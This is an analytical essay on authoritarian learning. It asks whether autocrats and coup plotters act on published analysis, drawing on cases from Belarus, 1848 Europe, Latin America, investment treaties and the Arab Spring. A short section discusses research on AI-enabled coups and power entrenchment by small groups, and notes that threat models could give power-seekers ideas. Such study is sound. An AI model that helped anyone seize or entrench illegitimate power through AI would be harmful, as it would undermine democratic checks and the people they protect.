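# Authoritarian learning and whether autocrats use published analysis of threats to their rule

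## Authoritarian learning and the steps from publication to effect

Authoritarian learning occurs when rulers change their beliefs, skills or procedures for staying in power after studying their own or other governments' experience. Political scientists have mostly studied what autocrats learn from events, such as a neighboring regime's fall, a protest that police could not contain, or a successful crackdown. Rulers and coup plotters can also read a large published literature on how regimes seize power, survive and fall, including scholarship, manuals, policy reports and technical papers. Whether this literature changes what they do is a narrower question than whether they learn, and it is harder to answer because a ruler who has just watched a neighboring leader flee the country already knows a good deal about what to avoid without reading any of it.

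### What counts as learning

Hall and Ambrosio (2017), in *Authoritarian Learning*, applied the term to regimes that take up "survival strategies based upon prior successes and failures of other governments". Hall (2023), in the *Introduction* to *The Authoritarian International*, widened it to include a regime's study of its own country's past. One of his examples is Viktor Yanukovych, whom mass protests kept out of the Ukrainian presidency in 2004 and who won it in 2010. Yanukovych thought that Leonid Kuchma, the president during the 2004 protests, had gone wrong by having no dominant party and by letting too many rival clans compete. So he tightened his control of state institutions and cut the other clans off from resources. When protests began again in 2013, the people he had shut out helped to depose him. Yanukovych had learned in Hall's sense, but by Hall's account the lesson contributed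 to his fall. A ruler who acts on a published analysis can likewise end up worse off.

Hall borrows from the political scientist Jack Levy the idea that learning shows up as a change of beliefs, skills or procedures. Beliefs are hard to observe in closed regimes, so he looks for new tactics, laws and institutions. This makes the concept workable, but a new protest law alone doesn't show whether its drafters studied a neighbor, remembered their own last crisis or simply reacted to current protests. Hall criticizes earlier writers for inferring learning whenever several authoritarian states did similar things within a short time. Such resemblances may indicate diffusion, a looser term for the spread of a practice in which one government's adoption changes the chance that another adopts it. Diffusion can happen through learning or through pressure from a stronger neighbor, among other ways.

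Autocrats can also learn from democracies. Russia's 2012 foreign agents law requires organizations with foreign support to register with the state. According to Hall, its drafters copied the American Foreign Agents Registration Act and made it more restrictive. If he is right, the model had been public since 1938, so its availability can't explain why the Russian government wanted it in 2012.

### The color revolutions and the Arab Spring

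The color revolutions were mass protests, mostly over rigged elections, that removed governments in Serbia (2000), Georgia (2003), Ukraine (2004) and Kyrgyzstan (2005). Rulers nearby had reason to feel threatened. Protesters in Belgrade shouted that after Slobodan Milošević, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, the president of Belarus, would be next. In May 2005 Uzbek forces massacred protesters in the city of Andijon, which Hall calls the first successful effort to counter a color revolution. Other governments lacked Uzbekistan's capacity for violence, or feared the repercussions if news of a massacre got out. Smart repression, which weakens an opposition while avoiding the outrage that open violence provokes, was more useful to them. Belarus became a testing ground for it, where the authorities infiltrated opposition groups and ran their own candidates to make elections look competitive.

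The Arab Spring was a wave of uprisings across Arab states that began in Tunisia in December 2010. The presidents of Tunisia and Egypt were out of office by February 2011. Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil war, and Libyan fighters killed Muammar Gaddafi. Algeria's government reacted quickly to its own protests and survived. According to *Authoritarian Learning and Authoritarian Resilience*, an article on how Arab regimes responded, both protesters and rulers learned from events abroad, and rulers did so especially where protests began later. The Arab Spring is useful as evidence because the protests started at different times, so rulers who faced them later could watch what happened elsewhere. But an event that affects several governments at once can also lead them to respond in similar ways without learning from each other, and an outside observer may find the two hard to tell apart.

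### Texts and their readers

One part of the open literature is strategy scholarship, which tries to explain why regimes, coups and uprisings succeed or fail. Most of it is academic, though Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* takes the point of view of a prospective junta. The subject is ordinary classroom material. In Statecraft's *How to build an authoritarian regime*, a George Washington University professor described a final assignment in which students pick a country and a date, then work out how to turn its democracy into an autocracy or its autocracy into a different type of autocracy.

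Activist manuals are guides to civil resistance, which is organized, nonviolent political struggle through methods such as strikes, boycotts and mass protest. Their writers intend them for a regime's opponents, but a police ministry can use them as a list of things to block. Technical research, such as a paper on recognizing faces in video, usually makes no political argument, but it can give a security service a capability.

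Commissioned advice is work that consultancies, scholars and publicity firms do for a paying government. Much of it stays private, so it isn't strictly published analysis, but it is a useful comparison because the client has shown interest by paying and the adviser can fit the advice to the client's situation. If such advice seldom changed what a regime did, one should expect even less from a journal article that nobody in the regime asked for.

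The readers of these texts also differ. A ruler probably reads little of this material in person and hears summaries instead. Security services can assign staff to read it. Hall places much of the learning in bodies such as the interior ministry, the security council and the security service, and in 2005 Belarus's KDB compiled a dossier on the color revolutions. A coup plotter has no such staff and has good reason to leave no record of what they read, which makes their reading hard to study. Plotters and rulers also draw on the same research for opposite purposes, since a study of why coups fail is useful for coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to make a coup harder, such as promoting loyalists and setting up rival armed forces. Another reader is the official or executive in a democracy who lawfully holds some power and might want more than the law allows. Policy reports often address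 this person directly, as someone who could prevent the abuse.

### Four steps

The closest existing framework comes from a debate about science publishing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps people who guard against misuse. They consider whether would-be attackers will read and understand the work, how much more they would need before they could act on it, and whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway. This last condition, which they call "counterfactual possession", includes discovering the knowledge independently, hearing it from other attackers or reading it in someone else's publication.

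Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning also applies to political texts, with one change. They mostly have in mind a reader who wants to build or break something, while a ruler usually has to make a decision, such as whether to ban a march, tolerate it, or arrest the organizers beforehand. It therefore helps to trace a text's influence as far as that decision.

1. Access: the reader can get the text, in a language that they or their staff understand.
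2. Attention: someone relevant reads it.
3. Use: it shapes a decision.
4. Difference made: without the text, the decision would have been worse for the reader's aims.

Suppose a political scientist publishes a free online article showing that governments fall more often after a rigged vote when volunteers photograph the tally sheet at every polling station and release their own total the same night. An analyst in an autocracy's interior ministry reads it and writes a two-page summary, and the minister argues from the summary when the cabinet meets to settle the wording of a ban on phones in polling stations. The article has now passed the steps of access, attention and use. But the ministry had drafted the ban eight months earlier, after its embassy in a neighboring capital reported that a volunteer count had brought crowds into the streets. The article added nothing to that draft, and the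 cabinet would have agreed on an equally effective ban at the same meeting without it, so the article fails the fourth step, effect.

A historian who found only the minutes of that meeting would conclude that the article led to the ban. Real evidence is usually this limited. Minutes, citations and translated copies can show that officials paid attention to a text, and sometimes that they used it. Showing that the text changed their decision requires a comparison with, for example, an earlier draft of the policy or a similar government whose officials never saw the text.

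Lack of access to information rarely stops regimes from learning. One of Hall's interviewees joked that 90 per cent of what a regime needs to know is on Google. With so much available, a regime can nearly always find a substitute for any single text, which is a reason to doubt that each text matters much.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. The security service of a long-lived autocracy may well be above that zone, since it has decades of files on its own opponents, and a lone plotter without troops is probably below it. Newcomers with real resources are likelier to benefit, such as an elected leader who starts to dismantle the checks on his office and has no experienced secret police to ask. This is a guess based on the framework, and the record may not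 support it.

Prior knowledge doesn't quite settle the fourth step, however, because a publication can also draw attention to what its reader already knows. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines such hazards as risks that arise when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In its typology, which *Types of information hazards* on the Effective Altruism Forum summarizes, an idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without detailed specifications. An attention hazard arises when someone merely draws attention to a potent idea, even one that is already known. A general may know that the presidential guard is understaffed on holidays but not think of that as an opportunity until he reads a chapter on timing. The test therefore has to be what the reader would have decided without the publication, which depends only partly on what the reader already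 knew.

If a rival scholar would have published the same finding a month later, the article made almost no difference, though the body of research it belongs to may have made a large one. Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers deciding whether to publish should not use this as an excuse, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. A history of what rulers learned does need to take it into account, so it makes sense to ask what difference the whole literature made, as well as the single article.

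Opponents of a regime go through the same four steps. The volunteers in the invented country can also read the article and hide their cameras. Whether publication helps them more than the ministry depends on how quickly they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that disclosing a software flaw often favors the defense because programmers can write a patch in weeks and send it to every user. They contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that one researcher published in 2003. Landlords could fully fix it only by replacing the system. Constitutional safeguards look more like the locks, because reforming an army's chain of command takes years and requires the consent of people who may benefit from leaving it alone.

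### Blueprint and pretext

A reader can use a text as a blueprint, taking guidance from it on what to do, or as a pretext, citing it in public to justify something already intended. The minister in the example would be using the article as a pretext if he held it up on television and said that foreign professors are training the opposition to fake election results. He could do this without reading beyond the title. The same text can serve both purposes. A copied foreign statute often does, because it gives the government both wording to use and an answer to foreign critics.

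Autocrats' use of published analysis as guidance leaves different traces from its use as justification. Guidance tends to turn up in internal papers, and the resulting measure should match the text in some detail that officials would have been unlikely to think of themselves. Justification turns up in speeches and state media, often after officials have begun to act. When a president denounces a foreign book, it shows that someone in his office knows of it, but this is weak evidence that anyone learned from it. Pretexts can still matter because a plausible excuse may make a crackdown politically easier, but most governments already have plenty of excuses.

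Leaving out operational detail makes a text less useful as a blueprint, but it doesn't stop propagandists from using the text as a pretext, because they need only the topic and the author's nationality.

### Writing about AI and entrenchment

AI-enabled entrenchment is the use of AI by a person or small group to seize power or make their hold on it very hard to reverse. Some people who publish analysis of how this could happen worry about who reads it. In *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar concedes that publicizing how small groups could gain great power might "directly give power-seeking actors ideas". She considers detailed threat models easier to misuse than mitigations such as transparency measures and audits of AI systems. Some of the intended readers are also people who might misuse the analysis. The summary of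 *AI-enabled coups*, a report by the research organization Forethought, urges people "at labs or governments" to act and also lists heads of state and the leaders of AI projects among those most likely to stage a coup. One commenter on that summary raised, without endorsing it, the possibility that leaders who believe in the danger might install their own allies to supervise AI companies and call it prevention. How much weight these worries deserve depends partly on what rulers and plotters did with earlier writing about gaining and keeping power.

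## Why rulers may learn more from vivid events than from texts

Scholars who study how political practices spread between countries disagree about how people in power form their beliefs, which affects what regimes are likely to read. In one view, rulers are rational learners who weigh all the evidence they can get, including scholarship. The political scientist Kurt Weyland argues in *Making Waves* (2014) that people respond mostly to a few striking events abroad and draw conclusions that the events don't support. In a third view, the learning happens in security services and party schools, the academies where ruling parties train officials. Their staff read as part of their jobs, whatever the ruler is worried about.

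### What a neighbor's fall is worth as evidence

Suppose a ruler thinks that a regime like his has a 2 per cent chance of falling in any year, and is about as sure of this as if he had watched 100 such regimes for a year each and seen two fall. Then the government next door falls. If he learns rationally, he now counts three falls in 101 cases, and his estimate rises to about 3 per cent. If an adviser had instead given him a study of 400 further regime-years with 20 falls, he would count 22 falls in 500, and his estimate would rise to 4.4 per cent. On these numbers, the study should raise his estimate more than the collapse next door does.

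The neighbor may deserve extra weight, since it probably resembles the ruler's own country more than the average regime in a data set does. If he counts it as ten cases, he gets 12 falls in 110, or about 11 per cent. So a rational learner can also react strongly to one event, provided the two countries are that similar. A ruler with good grounds to feel safe may also skip the reading, because it takes time. But it isn't rational to ignore relevant evidence that is easy to get and act on a single dramatic case instead.

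Weyland thinks that people regularly do this. In his theory of bounded rationality, people with limited information and attention make decisions using mental shortcuts, and he takes two of these from cognitive psychology. The availability heuristic leads people to give too much weight to events that come easily to mind because they are vivid or dramatic. In the example, the ruler thinks about the neighbor's fall and never considers the other 400 regime-years. The representativeness heuristic leads people to overrate similarity and draw firm conclusions from small samples. Here the ruler gives the neighbor the weight of ten cases, or fifty, because both countries have an aging president and an angry public in the capital.

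Loss aversion is a separate tendency that concerns what people want more than what they believe. People try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size, and they tend to regard what they already have as theirs by right. Those who hold power, land or rank are therefore likely to fight harder to keep them than challengers fight to take them. A ruler who overestimates a threat and also dreads losing power will probably overreact.

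Weyland's theory contrasts vivid events with careful calculation of costs and benefits. It isn't about books, but it has fairly clear implications for them. A study of how regimes fall is seldom vivid and usually covers many cases, so in quiet years it should rarely change a ruler's mind. It is more likely to do so after a shock, when officials want to understand what has just happened, but they will then probably prefer texts about that one event, even bad ones.

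If the organizational account is right, we should expect steady reading. A security service can have a desk for each neighboring country and analysts who must file reports even when nothing has happened. The Belarusian KDB's dossier on the color revolutions could have come from this routine or from alarm after the protests in Ukraine.

Weyland also gives organizations a role, mainly in restraining hasty action. Party and union leaders have more information and experience than ordinary people, so in his view mental shortcuts mislead them less. When revolution in Russia set off unrest further west in 1917, these leaders judged that the middle of a total war was the wrong time to challenge their governments, and they worked to calm the unrest. The wave of challenges came in late 1918.

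The kind of organization also matters. Weyland (2019) argues in *A Theory of Reactionary Waves* that broad parties with internal debate come closer to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, while tight-knit organizations that demand uniformity make the distortions worse. The secret police of a personal dictatorship sounds more like the second kind. If so, its analysts could read a lot of good scholarship and still send up reports that confirm what the ruler already fears.

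### The revolutions of 1848

Weyland's main historical case is the wave of revolutions that began when the French king, Louis Philippe, fell on February 24, 1848. Protest reached Baden on February 27, Stuttgart on March 3, Munich on March 6, Vienna on March 13, Berlin on March 18 and Copenhagen on March 20. Even with the communications of the 1840s, this was the fastest spread of its kind in Weyland's comparison. In South America, by contrast, challenges to military rule came about five years on average after the Southern European transitions of the mid-1970s that helped inspire them.

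The fast wave of 1848 achieved much less. Weyland measures results with the Polity index, which scores governments from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. Ten of the 18 scored European states in his 1848 table ended the period where they had started, while the South American countries gained 11 points on average between 1974 and 1990. He concedes that the index has serious problems and thinks it greatly overrates Austria's progress, but the contrast is so large that some wrong scores would not erase it. He explains that people in 1848 saw one king fall and assumed their own would fall as easily, although most of the other monarchs still commanded loyal troops.

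A quick and mostly unsuccessful wave doesn't by itself show that people reasoned badly. In *The Diffusion of Revolution* (2009), Weyland compares his explanation with three others: pressure from a great power, the appeal of liberal norms, and rational learning. He relies on how the wave spread and on eyewitness reports from all sides. His sources include the diaries of Karl Varnhagen von Ense in Berlin, the recollections of the Prussian general Karl von Prittwitz, and the papers of the Austrian chancellor, Klemens von Metternich. Diaries are good evidence here because their writers didn't yet know how things would end. Memoirs are weaker, since a general who lost control of a city has reason to remember the crowd as irresistible. Weyland concludes that the shortcuts played a crucial role and that other factors created favorable conditions.

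The defenders of the old order also drew rash conclusions from Paris. Many made concessions that they withdrew once it was clear that the army would still obey them. According to Weyland's *Crafting Counterrevolution* (2016), reactionaries shared the protesters' mistaken inference during the upsurge but then began to learn more deliberately. Weyland credits their long political experience and their habit of open debate and collective deliberation, which helped them fit their plans to conditions at home and restore autocratic control step by step. If this is right, a vivid event dominates rulers' thinking for a limited time, and a memorandum or pamphlet is more likely to influence them in the slower phase that follows.

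Autocrats may also make protest more likely to spread suddenly by weakening the organizations that would restrain it. Weyland (2012), in *The Arab Spring*, argues that protest spread so fast in 2011 because repression had left Arab societies with few leaders from whom ordinary people could take cues, so they judged the Tunisian example for themselves.

### Latin America after the Cuban Revolution

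Fidel Castro's guerrillas took power in Cuba in January 1959. Leftists across Latin America concluded that they could do the same, and some took up arms. Conservatives and army officers likewise concluded that the established order was fragile. In Weyland's account, loss aversion made defenders of the status quo more numerous than its challengers and especially fierce. Governments suppressed the guerrillas, and some also tried reform to prevent revolt. As the left radicalized further, the military imposed dictatorships in many countries, even in Chile and Uruguay, which had long been democracies. Brazil's military regime, in power from 1964, became a model for elites elsewhere because of its economic growth and firm anti-communism.

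The obvious rival explanation is American pressure. In *Revolution and Reaction* (2019), Weyland accepts that the United States condoned and supported the dictatorships but argues that Latin American elites took the main initiative. He used oral-history transcripts in Santiago, archives in Rio de Janeiro and Lima, and a published account of how former Argentine dictator Jorge Videla explained the junta's decision to kill opponents in secret and hide the bodies. Such sources can show how participants justified themselves, but they are less reliable on what those people believed when they made their decisions.

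One objection to the whole theory is that calling a crackdown an overreaction requires knowing how large the leader thought the threat was and how large it really was, and both are hard to establish. A convincing study would need records, which few dictatorships leave, of the leader's beliefs from before the foreign event through to the decision, and ideally of the beliefs of colleagues who saw the same event.

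The reaction may also have been reasonable. Suppose a junta would lose 100 units of whatever it values in a revolution and 3 in a crackdown. It gains by cracking down whenever it puts the chance of revolution above 3 per cent. A junta that puts the chance at 5 per cent and one that puts it at 50 per cent will both crack down, so we can't tell from their conduct whose estimate was distorted. Cuban landowners had lost their estates and many had gone into exile. Even a small chance of that could alarm a landowner in Peru or Brazil who wasn't relying on a mental shortcut, and the chance had presumably risen because guerrillas were already copying Castro.

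Weyland answers mostly with comparisons. Left and right made the same error about how easily existing regimes would fall, though they had opposite interests, and the right defeated the left everywhere. Organizations also reacted differently to the same Cuban example depending on how they were run, which is odd if they were simply weighing the same information. And in 1848 the same people reasoned worse during the upsurge than afterwards.

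The left's defeat is the weakest of these points, because repression may have caused it, and the existing order may have been fragile without that repression. The comparison between organizations is stronger, though a broad party and a tight-knit one also differ in what they stand to lose. Weyland makes a good case that the Cuban example shaped what people thought was possible, but it is much less certain that conservatives feared it more than they should have. This matters for the influence of texts, because a good analysis could persuade a ruler who weighs evidence sensibly.

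### A risk written into the treaties

Investment treaties allow a cleaner test in some respects, because legal claims against a government have dates and sums. In October 2001 Pakistan's law secretary learned that a Swiss company was claiming more than $110 million under a bilateral investment treaty, which lets foreign investors take a government to international arbitration outside its own courts. The secretary called the attorney general, Makhdoom Ali Khan, a leading expert on international law. Khan "did not have a clue" what the claim was based on and looked it up on Google. He could find no file on the treaty's negotiation in any ministry. Officials had thought of such treaties as tokens of goodwill and something for the press.

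Poulsen (2011) tells this story in *Sacrificing Sovereignty by Chance* and argues that it was typical. One award cost the Czech government more than $350 million with interest, as much as its entire health budget. In 2006 Argentina faced 30 pending cases worth an estimated $17 billion.

Poulsen and Aisbett (2013), in *When the Claim Hits*, conclude that developing countries often ignored the risks of investment treaties until they faced a claim themselves. They compare this to experiments in which people tend to ignore unlikely but severe dangers when no vivid example comes to mind. The paper grew out of a chapter of Poulsen's thesis, which combined archives, statistical analysis and more than 100 interviews with officials, lawyers and insurers. The statistical analysis compared how many treaties a developing country entered into before and after its first known claim.

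- Participation dropped strongly, and the timing of the drop coincided with the first claim.
- Governments reacted less to claims against other countries in their region than to claims against themselves.
- They cut back more on treaties with potentially significant economic consequences than on what Poulsen calls "photo-opportunity" treaties.
- In an analysis of pairs of countries, claims against a government made it less likely to sign a new treaty. Claims that the other country's investors had brought made no difference.

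The finding about the other country's investors is perhaps the most telling, since a careful negotiator would have wanted to know whether the prospective partner's companies tended to sue.

But officials had less to read than this suggests. The treaty texts were available, and law journals discussed an early award against Sri Lanka in 1992. Most other early claims stayed secret, including one in which a German paper company won 2.3 million Deutschmarks from Poland in 1995. Poulsen considers the publications of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, by far the most important source on investment rules for officials in developing countries. Yet in 1998, with more than 1,500 treaties signed, UNCTAD described information on how they worked in practice as "sketchy and anecdotal". An official who had read the standard publications carefully could have come away reassured. Secrecy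 may also explain part of the weak response to claims against neighbors. A rational learner would also take a claim against his own country more seriously than one against another, because he would learn more from it about his own treaties and the investors who use them.

The study is decent evidence that governments can sign treaties that give up a great deal without examining a danger a lawyer could have found in the text. Its findings apply only partly to threats against a regime. Treaties were a minor matter that ministers signed on state visits, but a ruler's survival occupies him and a large staff every day. A coup next door is also harder to miss than a confidential arbitration. The larger difference is that a government survives its first claim under a treaty and can then sign fewer of them, while a ruler who falls to his first serious uprising cannot learn from it. Rulers have to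 learn from failed plots, protests they survived, and the falls of other rulers. The comparison probably works best for dangers that no regime has visibly suffered yet, where the only warnings are written.

The investment study also exposes a weakness in the bounded-rationality account. Governments responded little to claims against other countries, yet people across half of Europe responded to the fall of a foreign king. Vividness can explain this difference only if researchers judge how vivid each event was independently of the response to it.

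The three accounts differ most clearly in what officials should be doing in years when nothing dramatic has happened.

| Theory | Reading in quiet years | After a regime falls abroad | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational learning | Officials read relevant work that is easy to get, and their estimates shift with it | The reaction depends on how similar the two countries really are | Officials know of a good study and act on one dramatic case instead |
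| Bounded rationality | Texts seldom affect decisions | A fast, strong reaction even where the countries differ, and a sudden demand for texts about that event | A text changes policy with no striking event before it |
| Organizational learning | Analysts read and report steadily, whether or not the ruler pays attention | Relevant reports already exist when the crisis comes | Reading begins only after a shock and stops as the alarm fades |

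## Interviews and case studies of regimes after the color revolutions and the Arab Spring

Theories of rational, bounded and organizational learning make different predictions about when officials read, but a crackdown looks the same from outside under all three. To tell the theories apart, researchers have to find out what the people who ordered the crackdown had seen, heard or read beforehand. They usually use process tracing, following a decision step by step through its records and the accounts of people who took part in it.

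The researcher first sets out what must have happened if the explanation is right, then looks for evidence of each step. For example, if Belarusian police copied a tactic from abroad, someone in Belarus must have known about it before the police used it. If nobody did, the police didn't copy it. Finding that somebody did adds only a little support, because officials know about many foreign tactics that they never copy. A memo that described the foreign operation and proposed repeating it, dated before the police received their orders, would nearly prove the claim. Dictatorships rarely release such memos, so studies of learning rely heavily on interviews.

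### Hall's interviews

In *Measuring Authoritarian Tendencies in Belarus, Moldova, Russia, and Ukraine* (2023), the methods chapter of his book, Hall says that he used process tracing and interviews to study the four countries. He doesn't consider all of them authoritarian, but in each some leaders tried to concentrate power. According to Dukalskis (2024), who reviewed the book, the interviewees were experts and insiders in each country, and Hall's access in Belarus seems to have been especially good. The book's *Introduction* alone cites at least 14 interviews, each identified by a code of letters and digits.

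Anonymity presumably made people readier to talk, but it leaves readers unable to judge how reliable they are. An interviewee who sat in the Belarusian security council in 2006 is a much better witness than an analyst who followed the news that year, and the interview codes don't distinguish them. A reviewer in H-Soz-Kult, a German website for historians, complains that the codes hide even the place and time of each interview. The reviewer also doubts that Hall did process tracing, since his chapters don't put events in sequence and search them for causes, and notes how often he writes "it is likely that" where he has only anecdotes. Another objection is that Hall treats the Andijon massacre as a successful move against a color revolution, although experts still dispute what the protesters wanted.

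Hall concedes that describing the networks through which regimes learn "involves guesswork", and he suspects that most learning happens where outsiders can't find information about it. One interviewee told him that much discussion takes place in state sanatoria. Nikolai Patrushev, a former head of Russia's security service, regularly held meetings while watching ice hockey.

Still, interviews improve on the older practice of inferring learning from resemblance. *Can authoritarian regimes learn?*, a thesis on Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, infers learning because the four regimes used similar tactics and built comparable institutions, which seem unlikely to have developed separately in each country. But the four countries also share a Soviet past, which could explain much of the similarity. Hall at least asks who met whom and what they talked about.

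### Belarus from 2000 to 2010

Belarus's Lukashenka and Serbia's Milošević visited each other regularly until Milošević fell from power in 2000. His fall worried Lukashenka, and the Belarusian authorities then began to work out ways of preventing the same thing in Minsk.

In 2005 the KDB, the Belarusian security service, compiled its dossier on earlier color revolutions and on protests in Belarus. It focused on the Orange Revolution, the 2004 protests in Ukraine, and Hall says staff at the Belarusian embassy in Kyiv supplied the information. He cites three interviewees, who argued that most embassies would have sent people to the Maidan, Kyiv's central square, and that Belarusians were certainly among them. Their inference is sensible, but it is weaker evidence than testimony from someone who had read the reports.

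The dossier analyzed a threat to the regime, but it was an internal document that drew on diplomats' observations. Hall mentions no published scholarship among its sources. A service that can send its own observers to protests probably has less need of foreign scholarship about them, though its analysts may have read some anyway.

In 2006 about 10,000 demonstrators gathered in central Minsk, and protesters put up a tent city. The authorities allowed it, then needed a great deal of force to clear the protesters out, and Western states increased their sanctions. This is odd if the dossier was any good, because a tent camp in the middle of Kyiv had been central to the Orange Revolution, and the KDB had studied that revolution a year earlier. Perhaps nobody with authority over the police read the dossier, or perhaps the officials who read it concluded that violence against a peaceful crowd brings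 regimes down, and so let the camp stand. Either way, the dossier didn't prevent the mistake, even though it covered this danger and the right agency had it.

When people protested again in 2010, the regime kept them from gathering in central Minsk, and the security forces made arrests quickly. Hall, citing two interviewees, calls the speed and force of this crackdown a direct lesson from 2006. The case for learning is fairly strong here because the same leader faced the same kind of protest in the same city, and the police changed what had gone wrong before.

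The interviews add only a little support, because people could easily tell this story afterwards whether or not it was true. Suppose nine in ten well-placed Belarusians would describe the 2010 arrests as a lesson from 2006 if that were true, and six in ten would say the same if it were false. Hearing it from one of them would then multiply the odds by 1.5, which should raise a reader's confidence from 50 to 60 per cent. A second interviewee who picked up the story from the same colleagues would add almost nothing. Most of the support for Hall's reading comes from the match between what failed in 2006 and what changed in 2010.

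According to Hall, Russia then learned from Belarus. He cites the political scientist Vladimir Gel'man, who argues that during the protests of 2011 and 2012 the Kremlin copied what the Belarusian authorities had done in 2010. Hall emphasizes this because other scholars tend to treat Russia as the model its neighbors follow. He sees learning in the region as closer to an exchange among equals, in which a weaker state can have the better tactic.

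The timing fits, but Russia also had its own experience to learn from. Hall reports that heavy-handed policing in the Russian provinces had led to more protests in Moscow, so the interior ministry changed how it handled crowds in Moscow and St Petersburg. Belarus's example favored suppressing protests early and harshly, while the provincial example favored restraint in the big cities. Harsh policing in Moscow could therefore be attributed to the first example and gentle policing to the second, so the policing alone is not enough to show learning. That would take further evidence, such as a Russian official's record of what he took from each case.

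### Meetings, exercises and Google

Much of Hall's evidence concerns regular contact between officials. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics, and the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of some of them, hold training exercises for their members. The Commonwealth's anti-terrorist center uses such exercises to develop tactics against protesters. Regional bodies also collect their members' legislation, so officials in one country can see how another restricts the internet. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Autocrats* likewise calls international meetings and regional organizations "autocratic universities".

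The reviewer in H-Soz-Kult argues that training together gives officials an opportunity to learn but does not show that they learned. To answer this, Hall would need to identify a tactic that police in one country first practiced at an exercise and later used on a crowd.

Patrushev's 2012 trip to Algeria raises the same difficulty. By then head of Russia's Security Council, he flew to Algiers to meet his Algerian counterpart, Rachid Lallali. The council's website gave the topic as "the developments of the situation in the Middle East". Hall (2023), in *The Authoritarian International*, takes this as cover for a fact-finding mission on how Algeria had contained its protests. Patrushev also visited Egypt and Morocco after the Arab Spring. He could well have chosen those three countries to compare regimes that survived with one that didn't, or he could have had ordinary security business in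 North Africa, such as terrorism or the collapse of Libya. Hall names no Russian measure that came out of the trip.

Hall accepts his interviewee's joke about Google as a description of how regimes copy one another, but he thinks direct dialogue matters more. He writes that a person can learn swimming techniques on Google, but that the pool is very different from what one reads online. Dukalskis points out that Hall never tests the two explanations against each other and that they sometimes seem complementary. One test would be whether a tactic that the press had described in detail spread faster among regimes whose officials met regularly. If it spread just as fast elsewhere, the meetings probably added little.

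It is also unclear from the joke which search results the speaker meant. Google returns news reports, foreign statutes and videos of police operations as well as scholarship. An official who watches riot police clear a square in another capital on video is learning from an event rather than from scholarship.

Outside the former Soviet Union, Cuban officers taught in person as advisers to Venezuela's military and intelligence services under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. An adviser on site can see what his hosts misunderstand and correct it. The Cubans also had a reason to want the government to last, because Cuba relied on Venezuelan oil. Someone who publishes a study has no such stake and usually never finds out how readers applied it. If Venezuelan officers needed foreigners beside them to change how they watched their own army, published research alone was probably a poor substitute,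 though the Venezuelan government may have valued the Cubans' loyalty as much as their knowledge.

Politicians in Moldova and Ukraine often learn from colleagues. Many stayed on when governments changed, so a minister might have served in the government whose fall he wanted to avoid repeating. In *Learning from External Failure* (2023), Hall finds only limited evidence that the two countries learned from abroad. The *Introduction* also contains several smaller cases in which the source of the lesson is reasonably clear.

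| What happened | Source of the lesson | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus tightened internet rules a week after the head of Lukashenka's administration visited China and met Communist Party officials | People | A week is short for drafting a law, so officials may have started before the trip |
| Ukraine's ambassador to Moldova discussed the Euromaidan, the Ukrainian protests of 2013 and 2014, with Moldovan interior ministry staff during protests in 2015 and 2016 | A person, describing an event | It shows contact but no change in Moldovan tactics |
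| Five former Soviet states had laws on assembly, civil society and political participation with the same wording | A legal text | Copying is nearly certain, and Hall thinks the Commonwealth's assembly of parliaments was the likely channel |
| Belarus taxed unemployed people, adapting a Soviet law that had sent them into internal exile | A legal text, and memories of Soviet rule | The borrowing is clear, but the tax set off the first nationwide protests under Lukashenka |

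The texts in these cases are laws, which officials can copy almost word for word. A scholarly argument has to be turned into a measure before a ministry can use it, and researchers are then much less likely to recognize where the measure came from. They will therefore tend to find borrowed laws more often than borrowed ideas, so the absence of scholarship from Hall's examples is only moderate evidence that officials didn't use it.

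### Arab regimes after 2011

*Authoritarian Learning and Authoritarian Resilience*, which Steven Heydemann and Reinoud Leenders published in 2011 during the uprisings, started much of the discussion of what Arab rulers had learned from one another. In *Tracking the "Arab Spring"*, Heydemann (2013) argued that Syria's government was adapting to mass revolt through such learning and that other governments in the region were already using some of its methods.

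Bank and Edel (2015), in *Authoritarian Regime Learning*, compared Algeria, Bahrain, Jordan and Syria. Protests began later there than in Tunisia and Egypt, so the governments could watch the early uprisings. They found that the four governments responded very differently, including in how they used repression and material benefits. Bank and Edel avoid treating policy change as the same thing as learning. A government can learn something and be unable to act on it, or change policy without having learned anything.

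Bank and Edel argue that internal power structures, outside pressure and state capacity can all keep a regime from carrying out what it has learned. They use Bahrain as an example of a partly constrained government. In March 2011 the Gulf Cooperation Council, an association of Gulf monarchies, authorized a military intervention to put down Bahrain's protests, supplying soldiers that lessons from Egypt's uprising could not have replaced.

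Bank and Edel also found that regimes learned mostly from governments that were geographically and politically close to them. Weyland would expect this from rulers who overrate similarity, but a rational learner would also give more weight to similar countries, so the finding does little to distinguish the theories. It does suggest that general scholarship, which averages over many unlike regimes, is less likely to influence autocrats.

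*How Arab Authoritarian Regimes Learned to Defeat Popular Protests* (Lynch 2016) summarizes papers from a June 2016 meeting in Hamburg, where more than a dozen scholars examined how far Arab autocrats had learned from each other. Maria Josua found that regimes had responded to protest in remarkably similar ways, closing off public spaces and describing protesters, in nearly the same words, as foreign-backed provocateurs or drug-addled criminals. Thomas Richter and André Bank cautioned that many such responses, including jailing and torture, are obvious to any competent ruler and need not be learned from others.

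The participants also looked at apparent cases of learning that closer study did not support. In Tunisia the Islamist party Ennahda agreed to give up power in the summer of 2013, soon after the Egyptian army had overthrown the Muslim Brotherhood. Many observers assumed that the coup had frightened Ennahda into the decision, but Monica Marks's detailed research pointed mainly to Tunisian politics and disputes inside the party. Lynch makes a similar argument about Turkey, where part of the army attempted a coup in July 2016. Turkish officers had the example of several successful coups in their own country, and politicians of all parties had been denouncing the Egyptian one for three years.

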